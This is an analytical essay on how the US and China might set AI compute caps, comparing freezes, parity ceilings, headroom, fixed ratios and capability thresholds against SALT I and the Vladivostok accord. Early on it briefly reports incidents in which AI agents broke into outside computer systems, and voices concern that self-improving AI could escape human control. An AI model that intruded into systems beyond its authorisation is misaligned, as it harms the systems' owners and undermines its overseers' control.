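# Freeze, Parity, Ratio or Headroom: How to Set AI Compute Limits Between Unequal States

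## What a compute cap is and how unequal the two AI powers are

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power, or compute, that a state may hold, produce or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers need compute to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centers. The obvious parties to a cap are the United States and China, which have far more compute than any other country. No such cap exists today. The 2026 talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have not produced one, and the main outside limits on Chinese compute are American export rules, which Washington wrote and can change without China's agreement.

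Interest in limits grew during 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, recounts how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for "pacing" the frontier after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Pacing means running research on the most advanced systems below its maximum speed. The three men worry that AI systems that help build their own successors could push progress past the point where people can control it. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, so a limit that binds both rivals is appealing. Such a limit has to be set in numbers, and the two countries start with very different amounts of compute.

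### Why the limits fall on compute

AI development requires data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. Anyone with a copy of the data, algorithms or finished models can share it and still have it, so limits on these are very hard to enforce. Compute comes from chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect large installations, inspectors can count chips, sellers can withhold them from buyers, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production.

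Figures on supply and ownership support the last point. Five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that five American companies own over 70 percent of the total, and that Google alone owns about a quarter.

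It is easier to detect a data center than to measure the compute inside it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw (up to 286 megawatts once all four AI buildings run), and Huawei's sales record to infer which chips it uses. They estimated that about 105,000 chips of one model and 8,000 of an older one were in operation. Their range for the resulting compute runs from under half to about 1.75 times the central estimate. An inspector would have no trouble finding the campus but, without going inside, could easily be wrong by a factor of two about how much compute it holds.

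A compute cap also limits only one input to AI. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, that some small specialised models could be dangerous without much compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They would exempt small-scale computing from any controls and target industrial installations.

### The units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication like one done on a pocket calculator. Writers on AI measure hardware speed in FLOP per second and the size of a computing job in total FLOP, just as a driver measures speed in kilometres per hour and the length of a trip in kilometres.

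Nvidia's H100, a chip that spread through data centers from 2023, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for this estimate. It describes Colossus, a machine that Musk's company xAI built from 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, with a combined peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A person doing one calculation every second would need about 32 million years to match what one H100 can do in a second.

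Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye count Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 as about 2.5, so a hundred B300s count the same as about 330 Ascend 910Cs. One H100-equivalent at Colossus, including its share of the machine's other equipment, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, slightly more than an average household.

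A training run is the process in which a developer passes a very large amount of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. The size of the run is a product of four things:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds × share of the peak actually achieved

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. The run would take 10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Colossus's power draw, it would use as much electricity as 125,000 households do in the same 100 days. Chips are also used for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference.

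A national stock is the sum of all the AI chips in a country, each weighted by its performance, which is how *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) defines a country's total compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. The American share, about three quarters of the total, would need about one and a half times the city's consumption.

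### How much each side has

Parrack put the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. Phillips-Robins and Tan, writing in April for the magazine AI Frontiers, put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the mid-2025 shares of world AI compute at 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, or about 5 to 1. In the newest broad count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a little over 7 to 1.

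Part of the spread comes from the method of counting. Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 large AI machines from public sources and found 75 percent of the performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, very close to the Atlantic Council's shares. Their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much Chinese infrastructure is opaque. A fuller count has nevertheless lowered China's share, and a likely reason is that public lists also miss a great deal of American compute. Pilz and colleagues say that they cover Google's own chips poorly because Google uses them internally and hardly publicises them, and Google is the largest owner of AI compute.

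Epoch's newer count tracks chips mainly through customs records, which works because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture. Using this count, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead is still growing. 何 also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the performance, because it depends more on slower chips. A negotiator who counted chips without weighting them by performance would therefore put China's share of compute at almost twice its actual level.

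Smuggling is the biggest unknown in China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), published by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At Colossus's power draw per H100-equivalent, that would be a million H100-equivalents or more, which is above Epoch's median but within its range.

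Epoch's median estimate of smuggling implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, including about 1.3 million that were not smuggled. If the United States has about 15 million, the ratio is about 9 to 1 under the low estimate of smuggling, 7.5 to 1 under the median and 5 to 1 under the high estimate. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore covers most of the gap between the published figures.

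Estimates of China's domestic chip production also differ. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Phillips-Robins and Tan report that SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Measured by ownership, Chinese companies have just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch, whose count excludes smuggled chips. None of these totals settles how to treat data centers that Chinese firms rent abroad, which depends on the counting rules.

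Chinese figures can be quite different. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave the United States 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent, a ratio of only a little over 2 to 1. Wu spoke of computing capacity in general, and if his count includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, that would explain much of the difference. Still, two delegations using these two sets of numbers would disagree about the starting point before discussing any formula.

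The starting point also depends on American policy. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China would therefore fall further behind if it relied on its own factories. But in January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, which Phillips-Robins and Tan thought could mean 2 million chips. An H200 counts for about one H100-equivalent, so sales on that scale would have roughly doubled China's stock. By December the direction of policy had changed, and Nanos and colleagues write that the United States has begun to escalate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the same week, still describes Washington as facing a choice between a transactional approach to China and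 robust enforcement of the controls.

Round numbers are enough for comparing formulas. In the example used from here on, the leading power has 90 arbitrary units of compute and the lagging power has 10. This 9 to 1 ratio is Parrack's, and it is towards the upper end of what Epoch's data support.

### A gap of months

The two countries are much closer in what their best models can do than in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts American models at least several months ahead, though it calls such estimates necessarily uncertain. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, estimated the lead at several months or more. Parrack contrasts a lead of a few months in research and development with a lead of several years in compute. A growth rate converts a compute multiple into years. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. At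 that pace, a state with a ninth of its rival's compute would need about two years and five months to reach the rival's present level.

The large gap in compute has produced only a small gap in models. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese laboratories' world-class talent, their use of loopholes in the export rules, and distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so its account is not neutral. Another reason is that national totals overstate the difference between individual developers, because American compute is spread over many companies and much of it is used for other work. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion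 to the number of experiments run in parallel.

The ninefold advantage shows up in full in the quantity of AI at work. Even if the two powers' models were equally good, the leading power could run about nine times as many copies, in offices, laboratories or armed forces. In Parrack's example, the lagging power puts half of its 10 units into research, and a laboratory in the leading power matches those 5 units. The leading power then has 85 units left for running AI and the lagging power has 5, which widens the ratio to 17 to 1.

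Both gaps matter for a cap. An American negotiator can argue that the United States built its 80-unit lead and would be giving it up, while a Chinese negotiator can respond that the two countries' best models are only a few months apart, so China should not have to accept unequal terms.

### Five formulas

A freeze caps each side's compute at its current level. A parity ceiling sets the same cap for both sides. A headroom formula sets the lagging power's cap well above its current holdings, so it can grow while the leader stays where it is. A fixed ratio sets the two caps in a constant proportion, such as 5 to 3. A capability threshold forbids or restricts AI systems that can do specified things, regardless of how much compute went into them.

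Applied to the example, with 30 units as an arbitrary level for the parity ceiling and for the lagging power's cap under headroom, the formulas allow the following:

| Formula | Leading power (holds 90) | Lagging power (holds 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 |
| Parity ceiling at 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Headroom up to 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, leader at 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Capability threshold | no number | no number |

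At this level, only the parity ceiling would require either power to give up chips, and the leading power would lose two thirds of what it has. The lagging power may hold up to 30 units under both parity and headroom, which would equal its rival's total under parity but only a third of it under headroom. The 5 to 3 ratio allows the lagging power 54 units, more than five times its present holdings and the most of any row that gives a number, although it sounds like a harsher bargain.

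These figures are the amounts of compute each state would be permitted to hold. A state that holds 10 units under a cap of 30 has 20 units of headroom, which it can use only if it can make, buy or rent the chips. Because Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, most of a generous Chinese cap could go unused for years unless the United States also relaxed its export rules. A capability threshold would not limit the size of either side's stock, so both could keep adding chips as long as no system crossed the threshold.

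## Freezing both sides at current levels

A freeze is the simplest numerical limit to agree on. Under a parity ceiling or a fixed ratio, two governments have to settle how much compute each should have. A freeze sets each government's limit at the compute it already has, so it could begin on the day they agreed, and neither would have to scrap any chips.

A freeze would also stop the problem from growing while the two sides negotiate a more lasting agreement. If both stocks grew 2.5-fold a year, the pace Pilz and colleagues found for the leading AI supercomputers, the leading power would hold about 560 units after two years of talks. A ceiling of 90 units would have required no cuts from it at the start, but by then it would have to give up more than four fifths of its chips to comply.

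Most people who campaign for a mutual halt want to stop the training of more capable systems, not freeze national stocks of chips. The Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* collects their positions. The activist group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate, wants major powers to declare themselves willing to halt, in large enough numbers that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, would start with a conditional pause among company leaders, then bring in the United States and China, then everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence,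 but people would keep the AI applications they already have.

The idea of freezing the hardware itself comes from nuclear arms control.

### The SALT I freeze of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). At the same time, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had secretly proposed the freeze to the Soviet ambassador in January 1971, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. Under his proposal, neither side would start building new launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) until they had a formal agreement on offensive weapons.

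The agreement covered launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (FAS, 1972) barred both governments from starting to build fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those under construction. They could add submarine launchers up to a maximum, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The land-based figures below come from the State Department's (1972) letter submitting the agreement to Nixon.

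| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum after swaps | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Because every swap was one for one, neither total could rise, and the Soviet Union kept about 38 percent more launchers than the United States.

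Washington accepted the smaller number partly because it led in things the agreement did not count. It had 576 bombers in 1969, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). It was also fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that can each strike a different target, so it had more warheads on fewer launchers. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II* adds that American missiles were more accurate, and explains the higher Soviet ceiling as a way to keep the two arsenals roughly equivalent.

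The trend in deployments also mattered. FAS's *SALT 1* reports that the United States had not added a launcher since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the deal froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in payload, the weight that the missiles could carry. Kissinger, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, replied that the deal should be compared with having no agreement. The United States had no programme that would have improved its payloads in the next five years, whereas the Soviet Union could have kept building, and he estimated that the deal left the Soviet Union with about 25 fewer submarines than it could otherwise have had. The deployment figures support his argument, although he was defending his own deal and *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* portrays him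 and Nixon as caring more about having a deal before the 1972 election than about its details.

Jackson also predicted, largely correctly, that the technological arms race would accelerate. The agreement set no limit on warheads, accuracy, bombers or mobile missiles. The State Department told Nixon that he could keep converting existing launchers for the newer Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles. The Soviet Union could also put MIRVs on its larger missiles and so erode the American advantage. The OSD Historical Office concludes that unlimited MIRVs and modernization made the arms race worse. A compute freeze that counted chips without accounting for their performance would have the same gap, since a state could replace old chips with faster ones.

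SALT I also shows that a freeze saves less bargaining than one might expect. According to the official American commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the differences between the two forces "required rather complex and precise provisions". The delegations had to settle how much wider or deeper a rebuilt silo could be (10 to 15 percent), and they never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. The United States failed to secure a ban on mobile ICBMs and announced unilaterally that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement. Negotiators of a compute freeze would not have to argue over the ratio, but they would still have to define an AI chip and decide which chips belong to which state.

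Both governments meant the arrangement to be temporary. It had a five-year term, either side could leave on six months' notice, and its terms were not to prejudice later talks. The American delegation also warned that without a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The two governments did not sign the next agreement, SALT II, until 1979, after the five years had run out, and in those talks the United States insisted on equal totals.

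### A temporary lead made legal

The main objection to a freeze is that it gives legal protection to whatever lead exists today. A state with 10 units can normally try to catch up with a state that has 90, but a freeze would make that a violation. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* likewise calls it extremely unlikely that China would accept real constraints on its ability to close the gap. Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese experts for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, and they already see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

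The lagging power can take little reassurance from the 1972 precedent, because each side was ahead in something then, the Soviet Union in launchers and the United States in warheads. China is behind in chips and, by some months, in models, so it has no obvious advantage to offset a freeze at 90 and 10.

The case for a freeze is stronger when it is compared, as Kissinger does, with having no agreement. The American lead in compute is still growing. Suppose that, without a freeze, the leading power doubled to 180 units in a year and the lagging power grew by half to 15. The ratio would rise from 9:1 to 12:1, and the gap from 80 units to 165. A freeze would prevent both increases, and the leading power would give up 90 units of growth while the lagging power gave up only 5. This fits a remark in Astral Codex Ten's post that China, as the side losing the race, has the stronger incentive to pause.

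A freeze therefore helps the lagging power while it would otherwise fall further behind, and hurts it once it could have started to catch up. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that China will not reach that point within the next two years if it has to rely on its own factories, though Beijing may be more optimistic about those factories. Either way, the length of the freeze matters at least as much as the limits it sets.

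### Making a freeze acceptable

A short fixed term is the most direct answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates an expiry date highly because everybody can tell when it has arrived and many treaties have one. An expiry date could serve as a stopgap while negotiators work out better conditions for relaxing the limits. But developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the term preparing to expand as soon as it does. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation, founded at the start of the period, sets the safety conditions for going further.

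A freeze as long as SALT I's five years would forbid nearly all the compute that the two countries would otherwise have by its end, because a stock growing 2.5-fold a year multiplies almost a hundredfold in that time. To reassure a lagging power that worries about permanence, the term would have to be a year or two.

Compensating the lagging power with other goods is hard to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions looser export controls as one way to change Beijing's position, although it describes this as giving in. But under a freeze on chips, a lagging power that already holds its 10 units could not add the chips that looser controls would let it buy. The leading power would have to offer something else, such as trade concessions outside AI or chip-making equipment for use after the freeze ended. The equipment would help the lagging power expand its compute faster once the limits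 lapsed, which gives it a reason to accept and the leading power a reason to refuse.

Two sides can sign a freeze without agreeing on what its unequal limits compensate for. In 1972 the Soviet delegation declared that the Soviet Union's higher submarine limit only partly made up for American submarine bases abroad and the submarines of America's allies. The American delegation rejected this reasoning, and both sides restated their positions on the day their leaders signed the agreement.

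Another answer is to freeze only the development of more advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's version, both countries would slow the training of new systems but keep running the kinds of AI that people use now. This freeze would do much less harm to businesses and the public. It would also let the lagging power keep buying chips, so it could no longer complain that the law forbids it to grow.

A freeze would do less about the imbalance. In Parrack's example, the two sides are equal in research, but one has 17 times as much compute left for running AI as the other. A freeze on development would keep them equal in research while allowing the gap in compute for running AI to widen. If it also fixed each side's models at their present level, it would make a lead of a few months permanent. A common limit on training, as in the 2025 draft agreement, would at least let the lagging power reach the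 same limit.

### Freezing chips, production or capability

"Freeze" can thus mean different deals, and the people now calling for a slowdown have not chosen between them. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht notes that the industry has not decided whether pacing applies to what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide resources between current and new models.

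A freeze on chips fixes the stock. A freeze on chip production fixes how much each side adds every year, so the stock keeps rising at a steady rate. A freeze on capability forbids more advanced models and places no limit on either the stock or the additions. To compare them, suppose that both stocks have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that the leading power added 54 of its 90 units in the past year and the lagging power added 6 of its 10. If no chips wear out, the two sides would hold the following after two years:

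| What the freeze covers | Leading power | Lagging power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 90 | 10 |
| Chip production, at last year's rate | 198 | 22 |
| Model capability only | about 560 | about 60 |

The ratio is 9 to 1 in every row, but the last row is much more dangerous if the agreement fails. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan of this kind, in which states would ban training runs above a set size, restrict research that undermines the ban, and track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centers. Tracking lets inspectors locate the chips but doesn't limit how many accumulate. After two years, a training run that would take 100 days on the original stock would take 16, so if one side withdrew, the other would have about two weeks to respond instead of three months.

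Capping the size of training runs would also freeze capability only imperfectly because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Governments could combine several limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal with a co-author from PauseAI, lists production quotas alongside training caps and a global chip registry. Quotas would slow the accumulation of chips, but they would also bring back the argument about how much each country may have.

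### The counting date

Any freeze on chips needs a date on which to count them. Every chip a state installs before that date raises its cap, so announcing a freeze in advance gives both sides a reason to build as fast as they can. The side with better access to chips gains more from the rush. If the leading power reached 180 units and the lagging power 15 during a year's notice, as in the earlier example, the freeze would start at 12 to 1. A year is enough time to add a lot of capacity. Finke cites Epoch AI figures that put the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center at 12 months and the fastest expansion of a frontier site so far at about four.

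The SALT I negotiators closed part of this gap. The treaty barred both sides from starting new silos after 1 July 1972, five weeks after the signing, and it did not enter into force until 3 October. But on 6 May the Soviet delegation had offered to observe the limits from the day of signature, and the Americans agreed, so neither side could use the interval to start more silos.

The freeze did not limit what either side built before it. By FAS's count, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, and the final total of 1,618 included silos still under construction. The Soviet base level of 740 submarine launchers also included those on boats still in the shipyards, and only about 516 were in service that October. The Soviet buildup had begun after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so these figures are not evidence of a rush to beat the freeze. But the rule still rewarded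 whichever side was building, and the United States, which had no silos under construction, gained nothing from it.

"Under construction" would be an even looser category for compute, because a state could build empty halls and claim room for the chips it meant to install. Counting only installed chips avoids that. Negotiators could also choose a date that had already passed, so that nothing built after the announcement would count. A past date would help more now, because company leaders have publicly called for a slowdown and both governments have therefore had notice that limits might come.

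Basing the freeze on a past date requires a trustworthy record of what each side held then, and about a third of China's compute may be smuggled chips. Beijing would have to admit to those chips to have them included in its cap. If it didn't, its cap would be lower, but it would enter the freeze with a hidden reserve of perhaps hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

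## One equal ceiling for both sides

Under a parity ceiling, neither state can raise its cap by building before the counting date, as it could under a freeze. Beijing would not have to admit to smuggled chips to get an allowance that covers them, though it would still have to keep its real total under the ceiling.

The first argument for parity is about status. States treat one another as legal equals regardless of size or wealth, and a treaty that gives one state a lower cap marks it as the junior party for as long as the treaty lasts. Equal caps also spare the negotiators an argument over who deserves more. If caps can differ, each side can cite its population, economy, past investment or enemies, and there is no agreed way to weigh these claims.

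Each government also has to defend the result at home. If both legislatures reject any treaty that gives their own country a lower limit than its rival, only equal caps will satisfy both. The United States Senate adopted such a rule for its own country in 1972.

### From the Jackson amendment to Vladivostok

When the Senate approved SALT I, Senator Jackson won an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet limits. It passed 56 to 35, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). The Nixon administration had argued that better American technology made up for fewer launchers. Jackson replied that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", because nobody can freeze technology, according to a press account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

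He was less consistent about what should be equal, and each version he proposed would have produced a different treaty. In speeches collected by Arms Control Wonk, he asked on 3 August for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. On 11 August he wanted launchers counted with an allowance for throw-weight, or payload, and by 7 September he had added long-range bombers.

Two years later, Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, set out the choices for President Gerald Ford. Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, granted that equal totals were simple, easy for the public to recognise as fair, and in line with what Congress wanted. But he warned that a treaty capping only the total "could hardly be called arms control". He calculated that it would let the Soviet Union put multiple warheads (MIRVs) on up to 1,800 missiles, the same number American analysts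 expected with no treaty.

He saw more promise in inequalities that offset each other. The Soviet Union might start with 2,500 missiles and bombers to the United States' 2,250. In return, the United States would have 1,300 missiles with MIRVs to the Soviet Union's 1,050. Since the United States preferred fewer and better missiles, he thought it odd to reject a treaty that gave it the force it would choose without one.

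Another of Kissinger's options, "equal deployment rights", disguised the inequality by offering both governments the same two packages. Each could have either 2,000 missiles and bombers, including 1,300 missiles with MIRVs, or 2,200, including 1,050 missiles with MIRVs. He expected Washington to take the first package and Moscow the second, so their forces would still differ even though their rights were identical. A compute treaty could similarly let both states choose between a large stock of chips with a low limit on the size of training runs and a smaller stock with a higher limit. The leading power would have reason to choose the first option and keep its chips. The lagging power, with few chips but models only months behind, might prefer the second because it allows larger runs.

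Ford sought equal limits. In a memoir excerpted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, he recalled that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed him for equality. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Ford told Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974 that anything other than equivalence would be politically impossible in the United States. The resulting accord, recorded in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, allowed each side 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs until the end of 1985. Each side could choose its own mix within those totals.

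Equal ceilings settled some old disputes. Kissinger complained in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* that whenever Washington asked for equal totals, Moscow replied that American forces based near Soviet territory should count too. The Soviet side dropped this demand at Vladivostok. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, lists three more disputes that the equal ceilings resolved: unequal missile payloads, compensation for British and French nuclear submarines, and the alleged disadvantages of Soviet geography. This is good evidence that agreeing on a single number can end an argument about what each side is owed. The remaining details were still difficult, and the two governments, which had hoped to sign a full treaty in 1975, did not sign one until 1979.

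### A ceiling that fitted both sides' plans

The critics of Vladivostok objected mainly to the level. Sloss (1978), in *SALT Two*, compared the ceiling with the forces of 1975:

| | Delivery vehicles in 1975 | Ceiling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,147 | 2,400 | could add 253 |
| Soviet Union | 2,548 | 2,400 | had to cut 148 |

Sloss, a State Department official, concluded that the agreement constrained American programmes "very little, if at all". He thought the limit on MIRVs fit existing American plans, leaving room for ten new Trident submarines without retiring older ones. Kissinger (1974), in *The Vladivostok Agreement*, confirmed that the American government had matched the limit to the minimum programme it wanted for its own security. Sloss estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy about 120 missiles with MIRVs a year. That was less than half the rate at which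 it had once built new missiles, but still a very large programme. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) observed that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

American leaders also treated the ceiling as a target. Ford told reporters that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling" (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured building up American forces within the limits, according to *U.S. view of Vladivostok*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Jackson had got the equal totals he asked for, but he called 2,400 too high and urged Congress to send the deal back, according to another report in Papers Past.

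Kissinger defended the ceiling as he had defended SALT I, by comparing it with having no agreement. He projected 8,000 or 9,000 Soviet warheads by 1985 under the accord and between 11,000 and 20,000 without it. He argued that Moscow would accept a lower ceiling only if the United States first built up its forces enough to give it a reason. Sloss agreed that both countries could have built far more than 2,400 delivery vehicles, but doubted that either would have. So the critics were largely right about the number of delivery vehicles. The accord may have achieved more on warheads, though the width of Kissinger's range shows how little anyone knew about Soviet plans.

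An equal ceiling that starts too high still has one advantage, because negotiators can lower it for both sides without renegotiating each side's share. SALT II kept the limit of 2,400 and would have reduced it to 2,250 from 1981, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. That is a cut of 6 percent, and the treaty never entered into force.

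### Where to put the ceiling at 9 to 1

In 1975 the larger force was about 1.2 times the size of the smaller one. A ceiling set between them required the larger force to shrink by 6 percent and let the smaller one grow by 12 percent. When one side holds 90 units of compute and the other holds 10, any equal ceiling either means a drastic change for one side or the other, or delays the limit for years. The last column below assumes that the lagging power doubles its stock every year until it reaches the ceiling.

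| Ceiling for each side | Leading power (holds 90) | Lagging power (holds 10) | Years until the lagging power reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cuts 89 percent | stays where it is | 0 |
| 30 | cuts 67 percent | can triple | 1.6 |
| 50 | cuts 44 percent | can grow fivefold | 2.3 |
| 90 | stops growing | can grow ninefold | 3.2 |
| 180 | can double | can grow eighteenfold | 4.2 |

These are all parity ceilings, but they would make very different treaties. At 10 units, the leading power scraps almost everything it has, and the lagging power becomes its equal without doing anything. A ceiling of 30 is the midpoint in ratio terms, because the leading power cuts its stock to a third and the lagging power may triple its own. A ceiling of 90 freezes the leading power at its current stock and lets the lagging power grow to match it.

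The cuts would be expensive. If the United States holds about 15 million H100-equivalents, a ceiling at a third of that would remove 10 million from use. Those chips would be worth over $300 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. The true figure is probably lower, because newer chips supply the same processing power for less money and old ones lose value. Most of the chips belong to a handful of private companies. Washington would have to compel those companies to give them up, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

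A ceiling of 90 avoids these drawbacks, but for about three years the two sides would have the same limit without having similar amounts of compute. If the lagging power doubled its 10 units every year, it would hold 20 after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. In the third year alone it would have to add 40 units, four times its present stock. China would have to buy most of those chips abroad.

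The same gap between a right and the means to use it came up at Vladivostok. The United States was ahead in MIRVs, and Kissinger told Brezhnev that the Soviet Union could catch up under the proposed limits. According to the State Department record, Brezhnev answered that he did not see how. Kissinger said 1,320 missiles by 1985 should be easy. The right had some value even before the missiles existed. Sloss thought the accord gave Moscow the image of parity years before it could reach actual parity, and that Soviet leaders could use this politically. Beijing might value a high equal ceiling for the same reason.

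Under parity, the two sides therefore argue about the level of the ceiling instead of their shares. The lagging power gains most from a low ceiling, which makes it equal immediately while giving up little. The leading power would prefer a ceiling so high that it can keep growing and its rival needs many years to catch up. Both would most easily sign a ceiling that forces no cuts and fits their existing plans, as the ceiling of 2,400 nearly did. If they hold 90 and 10 units, that ceiling has to be at least 90, and raising it further would make it less restrictive.

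### Equal training limits with unequal stocks

Negotiators can escape this bargain by making something other than the national stock equal. The fullest AI proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence, if anyone builds it with present methods, to lead to human extinction. Its draft treaty sets the same limits for every country that joins:

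| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, including any made before the treaty | banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training without approval or monitoring | allowed up to 10^22 FLOP |
| Clusters of chips outside monitored sites | allowed up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| National stock of chips | no limit |

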